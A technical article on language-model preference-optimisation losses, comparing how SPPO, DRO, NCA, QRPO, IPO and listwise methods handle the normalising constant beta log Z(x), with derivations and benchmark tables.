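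When $\beta$ is already small, lowering it further gives the plain losses larger targets but barely changes their best policies, so a developer cannot use it to get a much stronger effect from either loss. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the average label of the KL-penalised optimum from 0.95 to 0.99. The averages for the plain losses stay at about two thirds and five sixths, because neither limiting policy depends on $\beta$.

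The training loss would also be a poor guide. On new samples, an untrained policy has an expected squared error of 0.333 per response, and the best possible policy reduces it only to 0.325. A large drop during training must therefore come from memorising the training responses. Point-sigmoid allows more improvement, since the best policy achieves about half of the reduction that a perfect fit would give. That policy can meet the targets for losing responses but not for winning ones.

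In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove a more general result about the missing constant. They study training on responses sampled from a fixed policy, with a KL penalty and a baseline subtracted from the reward. Unless the method reweights whole responses to correct for how they were sampled, training leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the baseline equals the optimal soft value, their name for $\beta\log Z(x)$. This reweighting is impractical for long texts because its variance usually grows exponentially with length.

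Point-mse has a baseline of zero. Its update direction is the average of $(\psi-s)\nabla_\theta\log\pi$, up to a constant factor, and under the optimal policy $\psi-s$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response, about 0.85 here. So if training started from the optimal policy, the loss would push to increase the log-probability of every sampled response with equal weight. This would imitate the reference policy and undo part of the improvement over it. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by a constant always adds such an imitation term. A small one can help by keeping the policy near responses the data cover, but in their theorem the shift shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The shift of 0.85 here is much larger, given that the labels lie between 0 and 1.

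### When the samples don't come from the reference policy

The weakest assumption, for LiPO at least, is that the responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The sampling settings that Liu and colleagues chose give a narrower distribution. Call it $\mu$. The average score over its samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[s(x,y)\right] = \beta\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)\right]$$

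This average can be positive, and it is highest when the policy copies $\mu$ exactly, which makes the second divergence zero. For the average to reach 0.5 at $\beta = 0.05$, the first divergence must be at least 10, or 0.25 per token in a 40-token summary. That much narrowing is plausible for these settings, so the conflict in LiPO may have been milder than the calculation suggests.

However, this remedy would raise the policy's scores by teaching it to write as it already does at a low temperature, which has nothing to do with which responses won. For small $\beta$ and squared error, the constrained optimum becomes roughly $2\psi\mu$, so the policy learns the narrower distribution along with the preferences. Because of this, and because real networks are not perfectly flexible, an experiment is needed to determine how much of the calculation holds in practice.

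### Calibrated targets for the four responses

Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the labels gives targets that a policy can meet. In the four-response example, the average of $\exp(\psi/\beta)$ over the list estimates $Z(x)$. At $\beta=0.05$ these exponentials are the squared-error target ratios, which average about 513,000, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is 0.657. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) describes one of several methods that estimate $Z(x)$ from sampled responses.

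The table shows the resulting targets. It also shows the best policy under each loss if these four were the only possible responses and each had a reference probability of 25%. The estimate of $Z$ would then be exact.

| Response | Label $\psi$ | Calibrated target | Squared error | Sigmoid cross-entropy | KL-penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.725 | 0.07 | 35% | 80% | 97% |
| B | 0.55 | −0.11 | 27% | 20% | 3% |
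| C | 0.45 | −0.21 | 23% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| D | 0.275 | −0.38 | 15% | Almost 0 | 0.01% |

Only A has a positive target. The first step of point-sigmoid training raises B's score, but under the constraint, A's growing probability eventually pushes B's below its original 25%.

With real responses, four samples give a rough estimate of $Z$. Estimating $Z$ from a list of $K$ responses caps every target at $\beta\log K$, which is 0.069 here, and A's target is already close to that. The estimate is probably too low, because responses with labels near 1 dominate $Z$ and a list of four often contains none. If the reference policy's labels were uniform, the constant $\beta\log Z$ would be 0.85, and even A's target would be negative, at −0.125.

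Matrenok and colleagues trained a policy towards calibrated targets and measured whether responses became more or less likely. When they trained on the reference policy's own samples, these became less likely overall at every $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.1. They also trained on preference pairs from an existing dataset, in which the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At $\beta = 0.1$, where the quantile threshold for gaining probability is 0.77, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At $\beta = 0.01$ and below, where the threshold is at least 0.95, both became less likely.

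Their best chat results nevertheless came from a very small $\beta$ of 0.0003, with nearly all the training responses losing probability. They suggest that lowering the worse responses more than the better ones makes the network favour even better responses it hasn't seen. But the loss doesn't control where the lost probability goes, and they found that models trained this way improved quickly at first and then deteriorated sharply.

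## Pointwise losses with the constant put back

To fit the calibrated target, a pointwise loss needs a value for $\beta\log Z(x)$. Four methods from 2024 and 2025 supply one. SPPO uses the same value for every prompt, DRO trains a second network to predict the value, NCA estimates it from the responses in the list, and QRPO changes the reward so that the value is known exactly.

### SPPO: one half for every prompt

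Wu and colleagues start from a game in which two language models answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better answer, and each model's payoff is its probability of winning. At the Nash equilibrium, neither model can gain by changing its policy, and the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. Such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, the equilibrium policy chooses each response with probability 1/3.

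An older algorithm, multiplicative weights, approaches the equilibrium through repeated self-play. In each round it multiplies the probability of every response by the exponential of its win rate $\psi$ against the current policy, $\pi_t$, and then normalises:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\psi(x,y)\big)}{Z_t(x)}$$

This is the KL-penalised optimum again, with the current policy as the reference, the win rate as the reward and $\eta = 1/\beta$. Taking logarithms gives a target for each log-ratio, $\eta\psi - \log Z_t$. SPPO, short for self-play preference optimisation, replaces $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$ and fits the result by squared error:

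$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \eta\left(\psi(x,y) - \tfrac12\right)\right)^2$$

Wu and colleagues prove that if every round hit its target exactly, the average of the policies from $T$ rounds would approach the equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their experiments run three rounds and evaluate each round's policy rather than their average, so the theorem serves more to motivate the method than to guarantee those results.

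The half comes from a limiting case in which the judge's verdict on each pair of responses is an independent coin flip and the list grows without limit. Every response then wins half of its comparisons, $Z_t$ tends to $e^{\eta/2}$, and $\log Z_t$ tends to $\eta/2$. But this assumption makes every response equally good, so all the targets are zero and there is nothing to learn.

Wu and colleagues also work out the opposite extreme, in which the judge ranks all the responses in a strict order. The constant is then $\log((e^\eta - 1)/\eta)$. For $\eta = 1$ this is $0.54\eta$, close to a half, but for $\eta = 1{,}000$, the value in their experiments, it is $0.993\eta$. They chose the half to allow for inconsistent preferences, and they suggest that developers could tune it.

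With $\eta = 1{,}000$, a response that wins 70% of the time has a target log-ratio of 200. Many responses can't reach their targets. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability one half has a log-probability of −139, so even making it certain would raise the log-ratio only to 139. In practice, the targets mostly determine whether each log-ratio moves up or down. As long as the log-ratios are small compared with the targets, the gradient for each response is nearly proportional to $\psi - \tfrac12$, as in a policy-gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that samples responses and makes those above some baseline more likely.

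Wu and colleagues draw this connection themselves, and it partly excuses the crude constant. When the samples come from the policy in training, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages zero over the policy's own responses. The constant then affects only the noise. SPPO draws new samples at the start of each round, so the argument is exact for the first step of a round and gets worse as the policy moves. (It is looser still in the experiments, which sample five responses and train only on the best and the worst.)

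The main experiment started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a third in each round. The judge was PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues ran DPO and IPO in the same way. IPO fits the difference between two scores by squared error. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The table gives win rates in per cent, corrected for GPT-4 Turbo's preference for long answers. The starting model scored 17.11.

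| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length after round 3 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 2,163 |

A DPO model that the company Snorkel had trained in three rounds with the same judge scored 26.39, so part of SPPO's lead over DPO may reflect how well each was tuned. SPPO also raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 22.92 to 38.77. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the third-round SPPO model averaged 66.40, slightly above the starting model's 65.74, while DPO and IPO fell below 65. With PairRM itself as the judge, however, IPO's last model beat SPPO's, which Wu and colleagues attribute to PairRM's bias towards long answers.

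The comparison with IPO is the most useful one here. For a single pair in which the judge is certain of the winner, Wu and colleagues write the SPPO loss in terms of log-ratio scores as $(s_w - \tfrac12)^2 + (s_l + \tfrac12)^2$. A little algebra splits it in two:

$$\left(s_w - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(s_l + \tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac12\left(s_w - s_l - 1\right)^2 + \tfrac12\left(s_w + s_l\right)^2$$

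The first term is half the IPO loss. The second penalises moving both scores up or down together, which IPO leaves unconstrained. IPO got worse over three rounds while SPPO kept improving, which suggests that controlling this movement helps. But the runs also differed in their targets, since SPPO fitted fractional win rates. Nobody varied the constant, so the experiment doesn't show whether one half is better than, say, 0.7.

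The accuracy of the win rates mattered little. When Wu and colleagues estimated them from only the two training responses instead of all five, the final score fell from 28.53 to 28.26.

### DRO: a network for the constant

The right constant varies with the prompt, and a network can learn to predict it. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, had in mind the logs of ordinary use, where each prompt has one response and perhaps a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their method, direct reward optimisation or DRO, trains the policy together with a value function $V(x)$, which takes the prompt and outputs a single number. With $\beta$ in place of their $\tau$, the loss is

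$$\tfrac12\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2$$

averaged over the data. Nothing in this formula tells $V$ to equal $\beta\log Z(x)$, but the optimum forces it to. If the loss is zero for every response that the reference policy can produce, then

$$\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{\exp(V(x)/\beta)}$$

and because the left side sums to one over all responses, $\exp(V(x)/\beta)$ must equal $Z(x)$. So the constraint that the plain losses run into is what determines the constant here. Richemond and colleagues conclude that the optimum is unique, and that the developer can train $\pi$ and $V$ as separate networks without enforcing any link between them.

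They also work out what a wrong $V$ does. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the training responses come from, and let $V^{\pi}$ be the best value function for a given policy, which is the average of $r - s$ over $\mu$. If $V$ stays fixed at some other value, the policy that minimises the loss satisfies

$$\pi_V(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[r(x,y) - \frac{\pi_V(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\Big(V^{\pi_V}(x) - V(x)\Big)\right]\right)$$

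If $V$ is too low, the second term in the brackets lowers the effective reward in proportion to how much more often the policy produces a response than the data do. It therefore has the strongest effect on the responses that have gained the most probability. In point-mse, which sets $V = 0$, this term reduced the exponential targets to a linear reweighting.

In most reinforcement learning, a value function is only a baseline that reduces noise. Richemond and colleagues stress that here a wrong $V$ also biases the gradient, because the samples come from a fixed dataset. SPPO avoids this bias only to the extent that its samples come from the current policy.

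The algorithm, DRO-V, takes a batch of prompts, responses and rewards at each step. It moves $V(x)$ towards $r - s$ and the policy's score $s$ towards $r - V(x)$. In practice, Richemond and colleagues multiply the policy's gradient by $1/\beta$ because they found that this works better. They suspect that the loss is much more sensitive to one network's parameters than to the other's.

The uniqueness proof assumes that the data cover every possible response, which real data never do. With one response per prompt, a value function $V$ that memorised every reward would bring the training loss to zero without any change in the policy. The obstacle is that $V$ depends only on the prompt and has to generalise from similar ones. This is harder with several responses per prompt, but a $V$ fitted exactly to each list would equal the list's average of $r - s$, and the remaining loss would depend only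 on differences between responses.

Richemond and colleagues report that DRO-V clearly outperformed KTO on UltraFeedback, with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They point out that KTO in effect assumes one constant for a whole batch of prompts. There is little other evidence on DRO. Matrenok and colleagues left it out of their comparison, partly because it had no public implementation and partly because training two networks at once loses much of the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.

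### NCA: the constant in the weights

A sigmoid loss can include the constant too. Chen and colleagues get there with a classification problem. Someone flips a coin and shows you a response that comes either from the optimal policy, $\pi^*$, or from the reference policy. How likely is it to have come from $\pi^*$? By Bayes' rule, and with $\alpha$ as the temperature that divides the reward,

$$P(\pi^* \mid y) = \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{w}{w+1}, \qquad w = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)}{Z(x)}$$

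where $w$ is the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the policy's own answer to the same question, $\sigma(\ell)$, where $\ell$ is its plain log-ratio. Cross-entropy between the two answers, written as an average over reference samples alone, is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,w\log\sigma(\ell) + \log\sigma(-\ell)\,\big]$$

The first term pushes the log-ratio up and the second pushes it down. Setting the derivative for one response to zero gives

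$$-w\big(1-\sigma(\ell)\big) + \sigma(\ell) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma(\ell) = \frac{w}{1+w} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ell = \log w = \frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha} - \log Z(x)$$

This is the calibrated target divided by $\alpha$. Point-sigmoid uses the same two terms and differs only in weighting them by $\psi$ and $1-\psi$, which leads to the log-odds of the label.

To calculate $w$ in practice, Chen and colleagues estimate $Z$ from the $K$ responses in the list. The first term is then weighted by each response's softmax weight, $e^{r_i/\alpha}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over the list, and the second by $1/K$. At the start of training, a response gains probability if its softmax weight is above $1/K$. For the four-response example with win rates as rewards and $\alpha = 0.05$, the softmax weights are 0.967, 0.029, 0.004 and 0.0001, so only A's probability rises at first,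 whereas point-sigmoid would also raise B's. The best response in a list always has a softmax weight of at least $1/K$, so its target is never negative.

The code's one departure from the derivation is that it passes $\beta\ell$ through the sigmoid instead of $\ell$, as DPO does, with $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set separately. The constant is correct only when $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.5$, A's target ratio would rise from 3.9 to 15, but a response that starts at a probability of 25% can become at most four times as likely.

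Chen and colleagues propose a second loss, InfoNCA, which trains the model to identify which of $K$ responses came from the optimal policy. It is the cross-entropy between the softmax of the rewards and the softmax of the scores. For two responses with $\alpha$ near zero, it reduces to DPO. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves the loss unchanged, so it doesn't need $Z(x)$, and comparing NCA with InfoNCA therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the constant.

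They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has four GPT-4-rated responses for each of about 64,000 prompts. DPO used the best response and a random other one, while NCA and InfoNCA used all four and their ratings. In the table, MT-bench is a GPT-4 grade out of 10, AlpacaEval is a win rate in per cent, and the last column gives the percentage from human comparisons with DPO.

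| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human preference against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.93 | – |
| DPO | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO on the best response paired with each other one | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

NCA is slightly behind DPO on AlpacaEval and ahead on the other two. InfoNCA, which lacks the constant, beats NCA on both automatic tests, so the constant doesn't seem to be what helped for chat. Using four responses per prompt instead of two did help somewhat, raising NCA's MT-bench grade from 7.32 to 7.52.

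On reasoning the picture is quite different. Here Chen and colleagues used UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs on mathematics, code and logic. For pairs with no ratings, NCA takes $\alpha$ to zero, which gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma(s_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_l)$$

The same calculation as before gives a target score of $\log 2$ for the winner, and the loser's score falls without limit. The models were tested on eight benchmarks of reasoning, coding and mathematics.

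| Average over eight benchmarks | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

DPO lowered the larger model's score on SVAMP, a test of simple word problems, from 85.9 to 67.3, while NCA raised it to 86.8. During training, the probability of the preferred solutions fell under DPO and rose under NCA. Chen and colleagues think this explains the difference, because the preferred solution in such data is often the correct one.

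That seems plausible, but the large gain on the 7B model probably has a simpler cause as well. Before preference training, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only the larger model on UltraInteract's preferred solutions. For the smaller model, NCA was the first training that made correct solutions more probable, so some of its 11.2-point gain may come from ordinary imitation. The larger model, which had already benefited from imitation, gained 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and code and DPO for general instructions. They also found NCA less sensitive to its settings than DPO, which sometimes collapsed.

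### QRPO: a reward with a known constant

Matrenok and colleagues start from the observation that $Z(x)$ doesn't really depend on the texts. Grouping the responses in the sum by their reward turns it into an average over the rewards of reference samples:

$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

Anyone who knows the distribution of these rewards can calculate $Z(x)$. Without that knowledge, the obvious approach is to sample some responses and average the exponentials, which for raw rewards fails badly. Suppose that the rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that $\beta = 0.1$. The exact value of $\beta\log Z$ is $1/(2\beta) = 5$. Most of the average comes from rewards around 10, ten standard deviations above the mean, and only about one response in $10^{23}$ has a reward that high. Ten samples would typically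 give an estimate of about 1.3. By the calculation of Matrenok and colleagues, the error of the estimate from $n$ samples, for large $n$, is

$$\text{std}\left(\beta\log\hat Z\right) \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{e^{1/\beta^2} - 1}$$

so a usable estimate needs about $e^{100}$ samples for each prompt, which is more than $10^{40}$.

Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward with its quantile among reference samples. The proof that this has a known distribution is short. A quantile is below $q$ exactly when the response is in the bottom share $q$ of the reference distribution, and a reference sample is there with probability $q$, so the quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1. The average of the exponentials is then an integral:

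$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

This is the same for every prompt, which also meets the condition that Richemond and colleagues give for a single constant to be enough. It is also the constant of Wu and colleagues for a strict order, with $\eta = 1/\beta$. For small $\beta$, $\beta\log Z$ is very nearly $1 + \beta\log\beta$, and the loss that Matrenok and colleagues train with is

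$$\left(\mathcal{R}_q(x,y) - 1 - \beta\log\beta - s(x,y)\right)^2$$

The developer still has to estimate the quantile $q$. Before training, they sample $n$ responses per prompt from the reference policy and score them with the reward model. The estimate is the fraction that score no higher than the training response. Its standard error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which is at most 0.29 for three samples and 0.11 for twenty. These errors are still large, but much smaller than the error in estimating $Z$.

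Matrenok and colleagues found that more samples helped steadily when the training responses came from the reference policy. When the responses came from a better model, one to three samples were nearly enough, because most of those responses scored higher than almost everything the reference policy generates. The samples should come from the unmodified distribution, at a temperature of 1. In early experiments, narrower sampling like that used in LiPO made the results worse.

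With a single sample, the label is 1 if the training response matched or beat that sample and 0 otherwise. For $\beta = 0.0003$, the smallest value they tried for chat, the target log-ratio is about 8 for a label of 1 and about −3,300 for a label of 0. Squared error works with such crude labels because it fits their average over similar responses, and because the policy never gets near −3,300.

Quantiles discard the margins between rewards. To restore some of that information, which a developer may want, QRPO can use any increasing function $f$ of the quantile, as long as the integral of $e^{f(t)/\beta}$ from 0 to 1 is finite. For example, the inverse of the normal distribution function gives normally distributed rewards, with $Z = e^{1/(2\beta^2)}$. In theory, the choice of function should hardly matter for small $\beta$, because smooth functions with the same slope at $t = 1$ lead to nearly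 the same optimal policy. In preliminary experiments, a logarithm did slightly worse than the untransformed quantile.

### What the QRPO experiments found

The comparison was unusually thorough. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods. They trained 216 of these for chat, one for each combination of two starting models, two datasets, nine settings of the learning rate and $\beta$, and six ways of preparing the data. They trained the other nine on code. They chose each method's best model on one set of prompts and reported its results on another.

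The other methods were DPO, SimPO and REBEL. SimPO drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token as its score. REBEL fits the difference between two scores to the difference between two rewards. ArmoRM, a reward model trained to resist length bias, supplied the rewards for QRPO and REBEL and most of the preference labels for DPO and SimPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

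| Starting model and data | Before | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO leads clearly with Llama. With Mistral, it is barely ahead on one dataset and tied with DPO and SimPO on the other. Without the length correction, it trails DPO on both datasets (46.6 against 49.8, and 36.7 against 39.0), although the second gap is not much larger than the standard error of 1.7 points. DPO's best Mistral model on Magpie-Air also had a slightly higher length-corrected reward than QRPO's. Matrenok and colleagues call QRPO "top-tier", which is about right.

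The code experiment used LeetCode problems, where the reward is the share of test cases that a solution passes. Turning this reward into a preference discards the size of the difference between solutions. A solution that passes 95% of the tests and one that passes 10% both become the winner if the alternative passes none. The starting model passed 20.9% of test cases on average. QRPO raised this to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2%, REBEL to 26.1% and SimPO to 22.3%. QRPO's lead over DPO is 2.5 points. The standard deviations, 1.0 for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO, come from sampling the same trained model three times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

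To check for length bias, Matrenok and colleagues also plotted each answer's log-ratio score against its length relative to the reference policy's answers to the same prompt, using the best Llama models on Magpie-Air. Longer answers had higher scores under DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO or REBEL. REBEL is a pairwise method, so the constant can't explain the difference. Matrenok and colleagues suggest instead that ArmoRM's resistance to length bias is preserved when models train on its numerical rewards, but lost when those rewards are converted to win-or-lose labels.

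The Llama model trained on UltraFeedback complicates this a little. Its win rate fell from 65.6% to 49.8% after the length correction, which usually means the answers were long. SimPO's win rate rose from 39.2% to 47.0% after the correction.

REBEL is the closest method here to QRPO without the constant, because both fit reward values by squared error. QRPO beat it in every row of the table and on code. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constant, since REBEL used raw rewards and QRPO used quantiles, but it supports including the constant more than the chat results of NCA and InfoNCA do.

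### How far off is one half?

For win rates, $\beta\log Z(x)$ is at least one half, and equals one half only if every response has the same win rate. How far it exceeds one half depends on $\beta$ and on how widely the win rates vary. The table compares win rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 with win rates spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7.

| $\beta$ | Exact $\beta\log Z$, win rates from 0 to 1 | Exact $\beta\log Z$, win rates from 0.3 to 0.7 |
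|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The first column of values is QRPO's constant. It would be correct for win rates only if the judge were certain about every pair and ranked all the responses consistently, because a response's win rate would then equal its quantile. Real judges give probabilities such as 0.6. Averaging these pulls every win rate towards one half, so a response that is better than 95% of the others may win only 70% of its comparisons. At $\beta = 0.05$ the constant is 0.85, and using it with such labels would make every response a loser. A developer who wants the exact constant can rank the responses by win rate and fit the ranks instead, but this discards the margins.

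Estimating the constant from the list is also more reasonable for win rates than for raw rewards, because win rates can't exceed 1, so no rare, enormous value dominates the average. At $\beta = 0.05$, with evenly spread win rates, the true value is 0.85, and an estimate from eight responses averages about 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The estimate is about as accurate as the win rates themselves. NCA depends on an estimate of this kind.

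When is one half good enough? One case is a large $\beta$. If $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of the win rates, then

$$\beta\log Z(x) \approx \tfrac12 + \frac{\text{Var}(\psi)}{2\beta}$$

For the four-response example, this gives 0.527 at $\beta = 0.5$, which is close enough to a half for most purposes. A developer can keep $\beta$ large and still move far from the starting model by training in rounds, using the policy from each round as the reference for the next. Matrenok and colleagues show that, for a fixed reward, $N$ such rounds with $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/N$.

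Using one half instead of the exact constant lowers the average win rate when $\beta$ is small and training is a single long round on fixed data. The SPPO loss is squared error on centred labels, so the earlier figures apply. For $\beta = 0.05$ and win rates spread from 0 to 1, the average win rate is about five sixths with one half and 0.95 with the exact constant. With win rates between 0.3 and 0.7, the averages are 0.61 and 0.65, respectively.

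In the other case, training samples often and stops early, and the constant acts as a baseline. One half is then an excellent choice because it is the average win rate of the policy's own samples. Subtracting it is like subtracting the group average from a list of win rates, but without estimation error.

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, kept the half for this reason, having decided that the average over each small batch would be too noisy. SPPO measures each round's log-ratios against the policy from the previous round, so nothing ties the final policy to the original model, and a small judge like PairRM can be badly wrong about text unlike its training data. RSPO adds a penalty for distance from the original model to the SPPO loss. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral 7B and from 38.77% to 43.66% for Llama 8B.

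At very small $\beta$, the experiments don't show which constant is best. At $\beta = 0.001$, SPPO subtracts 0.5, which raises the likelihood of about half of the policy's own responses, while QRPO would subtract 0.993, which raises the likelihood of about 1% of them. Yet both methods matched or beat DPO in most of their tests. Neither gets close to its targets, so how far training goes before it stops probably matters more than where the targets are.

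## How pointwise losses differ from pairwise and listwise ones

The pointwise methods SPPO, DRO, NCA and QRPO each supply a value for $\beta\log Z(x)$. Pairwise losses don't need one, because subtracting one response's score from another's cancels it. The common listwise losses don't need one either, because adding the same number to every score in a list doesn't change the loss. For training a policy, whether a loss changes under such a shift matters more than whether it handles responses singly, in pairs or in lists.

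### The other losses in the same notation

The pairwise logistic loss adds up the DPO loss over every pair in the list whose labels differ:

$$L_{\text{logistic}} = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

The pairwise hinge loss replaces the logarithm with $\max(0,\, 1 - (s_i - s_j))$, so a pair stops contributing once the winner's score is at least 1 higher than the loser's. SLiC, a Google method from 2023, uses this loss. In both losses, the labels only determine which response in a pair wins, so the size of the difference between their labels has no effect.

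ListMLE treats a ranking as a series of choices. The best response is chosen from the whole list, then the second best from what remains, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst,

$$L_{\text{ListMLE}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* that $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels at every stage and that, for two responses, the listwise loss is the DPO loss. The listwise loss uses the complete order of the responses but not the sizes of their labels, and it needs an order even when two responses are tied.

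Softmax cross-entropy turns both the labels and the scores into shares that sum to one:

$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j \psi_j} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Liu and colleagues print this formula without its minus sign, presumably by mistake, since minimising the printed version would penalise the best responses most. At the optimum, $e^{s_k}$ is proportional to $\psi_k$, so the loss uses the ratios of the labels.

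LambdaLoss, which Liu and colleagues recommend under the name LiPO-λ, is the pairwise logistic loss with a weight on each pair:

$$L_{\lambda} = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the rank of response $i$ under the current scores. The first factor is large when the labels are far apart, and the second is large when the pair includes a response near the top of the list. If the scores already rank the four responses in the running example correctly, the pair A and D has about 20 times the weight of the pair B and C. Each weight is the amount by which swapping the two responses would change discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure of search quality that gives most credit to good results near the top.

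The table gives the gradient of each loss for the four responses at the start of training, when all scores are zero. A negative gradient raises the score.

| Loss | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each score | −1.45 | −1.10 | −0.90 | −0.55 | −4.00 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy on each score | −0.225 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Pairwise logistic | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
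| Pairwise hinge | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Squared error on all differences | −1.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| ListMLE | −0.75 | −0.42 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | −0.113 | −0.025 | 0.025 | 0.113 | 0 |
| LambdaLoss | −0.233 | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.157 | 0 |

(The LambdaLoss row uses logarithms to base 2 and breaks the initial ties in the right order.)

In the pairwise logistic row, each pair contributes −0.5 to its winner and 0.5 to its loser. A wins three pairs, while B wins two and loses one. Labels of 0.503, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.497 would give the same row, because this loss uses only the order of the labels.

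A shift-invariant loss does not change when all the scores rise by the same amount. The sum of its gradients with respect to the scores is the rate at which the loss changes under such a shift, so the sum is zero throughout training. For sigmoid cross-entropy, the sum is zero only at the start of training.

### Squared error on differences: IPO and REBEL

Two methods fit differences between responses by squared error, so they are the most similar to point-mse. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) designed one of them, IPO, to fix a problem with DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one response wins every recorded comparison with another, the Bradley–Terry model needs an infinite difference between their rewards. The optimal DPO policy then never produces the losing response, however large $\beta$ is.

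IPO keeps the KL-penalised objective and takes the win rate as the reward. Under the optimal policy, differences between scores then equal differences between win rates, so the loss for a pair is

$$\big((\psi_i - \psi_j) - (s_i - s_j)\big)^2$$

Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and one always beats the other. Their win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and the optimal policy picks the winner with probability $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$. That is 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$, so the penalty still has an effect.

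Developers often have single votes instead of win rates. For these, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use

$$\left(s_w - s_l - \tfrac12\right)^2$$

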